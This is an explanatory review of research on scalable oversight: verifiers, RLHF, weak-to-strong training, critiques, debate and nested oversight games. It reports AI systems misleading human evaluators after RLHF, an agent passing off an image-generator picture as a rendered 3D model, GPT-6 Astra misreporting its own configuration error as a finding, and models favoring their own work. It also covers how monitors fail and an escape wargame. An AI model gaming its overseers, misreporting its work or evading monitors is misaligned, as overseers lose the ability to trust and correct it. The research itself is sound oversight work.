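d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E* and d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*, where *E* ≈ *kG* − *b*

Here *t* is training time, and α, β, *k* and *b* are constants. They also assume that α is larger than β, meaning that the model's ordinary answers improve faster than its selected ones. The gap then follows an exponential curve:

*G*(*t*) ≈ *G*∞ + (*G*₀ − *G*∞) × *e*^(−*k*(α − β)*t*)

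*G*₀ is the gap at the start and *G*∞ is the level it approaches. For example, if *G*₀ is 10, *G*∞ is 2, and the difference between the gap and *G*∞ halves each round, the gap will be 6 after one round, then 4, 3 and 2.5. The model predicts that most of the improvement comes early, that the gap may level off above zero, and that, for the same starting ability, a larger initial gap leads to a better final result.

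Sun and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, for ten rounds. The fitted curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the measurements. The model's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on a hard set of training problems and from 73% to 89% on an easier set. They also compared three stages in the development of a different model, with about a billion parameters. Its gap was largest at the earliest stage and smallest once training was complete.

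The formula describes the pace of improvement well, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A curve with several adjustable constants will fit many processes that level off, and assuming that α is larger than β already implies that the gap will shrink. The gap also results partly from how Sun and colleagues measure it. They discard answers that the model scores badly, then choose the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty for its length, so the selected answers would tend to be less uncertain even if the scores were useless. Lower uncertainty also need not mean better answers, since a model can become more certain of a wrong one.

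Answers from a better model can raise the limit. When the researchers added answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the hard problems rose from 49.2% to 52.5%. Its accuracy on the easier ones fell slightly, from 88.7% to 87.9%. Whether they added the answers early or late made little difference.

### Putting more effort into checking

DeepSeek tried to keep its verifier ahead of a model that was learning to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that there was no useful gap at first, because models often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The researchers trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons, so they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws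 were real. By that checker's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1.

They then trained a model to write proofs that satisfied the verifier. As the model improved, its errors became harder to detect in a single reading, so the verifier read each proof many times and the second checker reviewed any flaws it reported. This relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find. They used the resulting scores to train a better verifier, and in the last two rounds these scores completely replaced human scoring.

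The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results, so these scores don't depend on the verifier being right. Shao and colleagues report that the automated scores used in training agreed well with expert judgments, but not how large the gap was at each stage.

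Repeated checks can catch flaws that a single check would probably miss, if their errors are independent. If each reading has only a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 readings will miss it about 4% of the time. But more readings won't help if the verifier cannot recognize the flaw at all. Requiring a proof to pass every check also rejects good work. If each reading has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a sound proof will fail at least one of 64 checks 47% of the time.

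Using different verifiers is another way to avoid repeating the same error. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 imperfect verifiers. They use "generation–verification gap" in a different sense, to mean how far a verifier falls short of a perfect one, so for them a smaller gap is better. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one.

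| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| The model checked its own answers | 66.9% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver gives more weight to verifiers it estimates to be more accurate. It estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, and needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions. If verifiers make errors independently, those that often agree with the others are probably accurate. In practice, their errors overlap on hard questions, so each additional verifier helps less. Even so, Weaver came within 4.2 points of a perfect verifier, while choosing the most common answer fell 19.7 points short. A much smaller model trained to imitate Weaver's verdicts kept over 98% of its accuracy and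 cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

Weaver did have trouble with a set of very difficult competition problems, because so few of the 100 answers were right.

### Selecting for the verifier's mistakes

Even a very accurate verifier can approve bad work if it checks enough bad outputs. If it catches 99% of them, the chance that at least one of 100 independent bad outputs passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500, the chance is over 99%. A system that keeps trying until something passes can therefore get bad work approved without intending to deceive anyone.

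The damage depends on how often the system produces good work. Suppose the same verifier accepts 90% of good outputs. If one output in ten is good, about 91% of the outputs that pass will be good. If only one in a thousand is good, about 8% will be. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but on the harder task most of the outputs it accepts are bad.

Choosing the output with the highest score has a similar effect. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score will overstate that answer's quality by about 12.5 points on average. When answers differ in quality, a high score is still a reason to prefer one, but some of its apparent advantage is probably error.

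The attempts are rarely independent. Answers from one model tend to be similar, so 100 of them may give a bad answer fewer chances to pass than the calculation suggests. Training can make the problem worse, because a bad output that earns a high score makes the model more likely to produce others like it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results show that selection can reduce accuracy even without training. On two of the four benchmarks, choosing the answer with the highest average score from ten reward models was less accurate than taking the first answer, with accuracy falling from 78.0% to 75.4% on mathematics problems and from 42.9% to 41.3% on difficult science questions. Song and colleagues saw a milder effect when a model compared answers in a knockout tournament, where later rounds generally improved accuracy less than earlier ones. They attribute this to the surviving answers being more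 likely to benefit from the judge's errors.

Stronger models' errors are harder for verifiers to identify, according to *Variation in Verification* (2025), possibly because training has already removed many of the obvious ones.

### Training on human approval

People have the same problem. Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes errors harder for people to detect. They trained two small models, now several generations old, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs.

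The researchers then asked 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students with programming experience, to judge the model's outputs from before and after the training. The participants had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They did not know which version of the model had written it. The table shows their hit rates on questions that both versions got wrong.

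| Task and source of the training reward | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of human judgments on the same task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of chatbot users' general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, participants approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. In the first setup, 58.5% of their verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

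The comparison used the same questions for both versions, so the fall in hit rates can't be due to the trained model solving the easy questions and leaving only the hard ones. Participants didn't make less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, is responsible.

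The study tested a small number of programmers under time limits, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be for careful experts. An automated method that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance at detecting the flawed programs in this study, though it was almost perfect at detecting those from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

The AI monitors in Wong and colleagues' experiments likewise became less accurate as the model they were watching learned to earn high scores.

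## Can a weaker overseer check a stronger model?

A weaker overseer can catch some of a stronger model's bad work, but it usually catches less as the gap in ability grows. Researchers have tried to compensate by training strong models on a weaker model's labels, having models point out flaws to people, and having two models argue in front of a judge. Each method helps on some tasks but makes little difference on others. Overseers also tend to miss errors that they would make themselves, and models' errors seem to become more similar as the models become more capable.

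### Why the overseer's own gap is not enough

Suppose we could rank programs by difficulty from 1 to 10, and one model can write programs up to level 5 and judge programs up to level 7. That two-level gap is enough for it to check the work of a model that writes level 6 programs, but not one that writes level 9 programs.

A judge that works on one generation of models can therefore fail on the next. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement, and people decide whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to have an AI agent judge the work instead. The researchers set the judge's strictness so that it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as people did, then used it to judge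 two newer models.

| Models judged | Work that people accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, about two-thirds of the projects it approved were not good enough. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could track relative progress, but its approval of any particular project was weak evidence that the project was good enough.

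One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests a reason. The task was to build a 3D model of a bathroom and make a realistic picture from it, but GPT-5.5 submitted a crude model and an attractive picture from an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software. The judge lacked the same skill as the worker, so it was poorly placed to catch the failure.

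### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong generalization asks less of the overseer, which only has to label examples as well as it can.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, the researchers did the following:

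1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, then had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

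For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher recovers none of it. The measure shows how much of its potential the student reached, not how reliable it is. The student in this example is still wrong 30% of the time.

The results varied greatly between tasks.

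| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | Best way found to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
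| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies themselves, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last task is the most relevant to oversight, because developers use models that predict human preferences to judge other models' replies during training. Weak labels also worked worst on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people, unless researchers improved it.

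"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" predicted some success because a strong model has already learned a lot about most tasks. It argues that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. But a model that can produce something can't always judge it correctly. GPT-5, for instance, always chose the right word in the "a" and "the" test but misjudged some of the completed sentences.

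Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than these student models copied a small model's errors. The student models' pretraining data also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, but there may be no such examples for tasks beyond human ability.

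An experiment with images partly answers the second concern. A model that had first learned from unlabelled images was then trained on labels from AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, and became much more accurate than AlexNet. The researchers present their methods as proofs of concept, since none worked well in every setting. They also left open whether a judge trained this way would stay accurate once another model was trained to satisfy it, since such training tends to favor outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

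### When the student copies its teacher's errors

A student with unlimited examples should eventually copy its teacher exactly, mistakes included, and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct answers, which an overseer lacks. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did.

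*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on this kind of training. For tasks that sort examples into categories, the main limits come from the teacher's own weaknesses and from training the student too closely on its labels. The teacher needs to be accurate on new examples and appropriately confident. For tasks where the model predicts quantities instead, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions:

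student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

Under these assumptions, if the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. A student that copies its teacher perfectly is not guaranteed to improve on it. Without the assumptions, the bound can fail, because a student can also disagree with its teacher where the teacher is right. An overseer can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but checking whether the assumptions hold is much harder.

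Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at which errors students copy. They paired four small open models with three larger ones on 15 of the language tasks. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct answers | 86.3% |

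On these averages, the student recovered 46% of the gap. But the teacher started out more accurate than the student because it had already trained on the task. An overseer of a much more capable model may not have that advantage.

The teacher got some questions wrong that the student could have learned to answer from correct labels. After training on the teacher's labels, the student answered 72% of these correctly and repeated the teacher's error on the other 28%. It also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the teacher passed on knowledge the student would otherwise have lacked. Part of the 42% could be luck, since two copies of a model trained on different labels will not make exactly the same errors.

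Students gained more when their errors differed from the teacher's. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

### Using the strong model's criticism

An overseer can also ask a capable model what is wrong with an answer. The overseer then has to recognize a flaw instead of finding it. This works only if the model can detect the flaw and describe it.

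Saunders and colleagues used a model's verdicts or written criticisms to choose between two answers, then scored each method by how often the chosen answer beat the first one. If a tie counts as half a win, choosing at random wins 50% of the time and always choosing the better answer wins 75%. This scoring method puts producing, judging and criticizing on a common scale.

Models were better at judging answers than producing them, except when they could not do the task at all. On summaries, this gap may have grown slightly with model size. The gap between judging and criticizing stayed about the same on summaries as models grew. It seemed to shrink on most of the simpler artificial tasks, but not on the reading-comprehension test. The researchers concluded that both gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether developers could close the gap between judging and criticizing in general.

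Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might correctly judge a summary to be bad by recognizing the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be bad, without noticing any specific flaw. A gap between judging and criticizing therefore doesn't always mean that the model has detected a flaw and failed to mention it. The comparison also favored the criticisms, because a person, or a program with the correct answer, checked whether each one was valid.

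The criticisms did help people. In one test, some writers hid a flaw in their summary of a long text, and other people tried to find it.

| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People found more flaws with little loss of accuracy, but they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

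Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. People found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries but more than 30% of the best model's. Even so, larger models gave more useful criticisms of their own flawed summaries, so their ability to criticize improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticize. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to assume that this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would survive reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues later found that training on human approval made errors harder for people to spot, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

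People could also judge the summaries in about ten minutes, and nobody had trained the model to conceal its mistakes. A model that criticizes its own work could leave out the most important flaw. Using a separate critic reduces this risk. The Center for AI Safety had one agent review another's freelance work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out, which improved the results. This suggests that a critic can be useful well before it is reliable enough to make the final decision.

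### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Each debater has an incentive to find flaws in the other's case, so the judge only needs to recognize a good objection. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than guessing.

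*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes three sets of trials from 2023 and 2024, with both people and language models as judges. The judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Many of the human judges' errors in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

One of those trials shows that debate can beat consultancy, where the judge hears one-sided advice, without clearly helping the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones. In some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Debate beat consultancy in these tasks, but it was not significantly better than having the judge answer alone without the article. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate.

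Kenton and colleagues were still optimistic. They found some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable, which is what oversight of stronger models requires. In another version, where a model could choose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to reinforce a wrong choice in a debate than in a consultancy, so debate might provide a safer training signal.

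A newer experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern. On a fourth, greater capability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

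Debate would fail if the debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, and it could fail if one answer were easier to defend whether or not it was true. Other researchers have proved that some forms of debate protect against a dishonest model, but people's role in those proofs is different from simply deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

### How oversight fails as the difference grows

Engels and colleagues also tried to measure how much an overseer's chances fall as the other model becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict who will win:

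chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

*G* is the overseer's rating in the game and *H* is its opponent's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies. They expected general ability to have no effect on the ratings below some minimum, then to raise them steadily, and to stop raising them once a player had mastered the game. A toddler cannot play chess at all, and two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw.

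The last column of the table estimates the overseer's success when its opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer had to do | Which side gained more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers had to identify a secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
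| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behavior hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The overseer's 51.7% in Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random, so the higher figure doesn't show that Debate is much safer than the other games. Random players almost never win those games, so even 10% reflects some skill. The estimates generally fall further as the gap in ability widens.

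The result for hidden code is less worrying than it appears. More capable models did better mainly because more of their malicious programs worked. Among the programs that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape the overseer's notice. However, the programs were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

These rates are estimated from lines fitted to the results, not measured directly. They also assume that the overseer can get help from models of intermediate ability. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than checking the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed.

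For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an equally capable opponent but must check a model that is 800 points more capable. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles.

| Number of steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9% | 9% |
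| 2 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points ahead | 85% | 27% |

Dividing the task into four steps works best here, but oversight still fails two-thirds of the time. Dividing the task helps only if the overseer is better at recognizing bad work than an equally capable model is at disguising it.

Training through a similar series of models helped considerably in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment when the student was much larger than the first teacher. The method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences.

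The calculation treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. The games are also simple, and the models deceived only because they were instructed to. In the wargame, another language model decided whether the escape succeeded, so the result is poor evidence about a real escape. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that safety standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors are quantitative and that those for AI oversight should be too. They recommend designing tasks that favor the overseer from the start and become easier for it as it becomes more capable.

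### Shared blind spots

A single rating hides which errors an overseer catches. A weak overseer with different blind spots may notice something that a stronger one misses.

To compare blind spots, Goel and colleagues measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they should agree 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

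In one study, nine models judged answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. Every judge tended to favor models whose errors resembled its own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If neither did better without the choices, the judge caught at most 49% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors and at most 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

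Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also from different companies, tended to accept the same false basketball scores.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that sharing a weakness causes a judge to miss it. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to proving this. Researchers trained small models to have an unusual habit related to either Italian food or submarines. Other models, acting as auditors, then tried to detect the habit from the first models' internal activity. For the Italian-food habit, an auditor with neither habit scored about 0.65 and the submarine auditor about 0.57, but the auditor that shared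 the habit scored only 0.19. For the submarine habit, the other two auditors scored around 0.7 and the one that shared it scored 0.03. Each auditor trained to have a habit could evidently detect the other habit but not its own. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

Greater ability doesn't seem to make models fairer judges of their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more capable models favored their own work as much as less capable ones did, and sometimes more.

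The same bias appeared in November 2026 in some of the most capable models available. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Besides missing errors, an overseer with this preference would choose the worse of two pieces of work.

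Epoch AI's earlier tests include an error of this kind. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

The larger gains from dissimilar teachers suggest that an overseer with different weaknesses could help. But Goel and colleagues say it is an open problem how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. People are the most readily available alternative, and Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety still use them to grade work like this.
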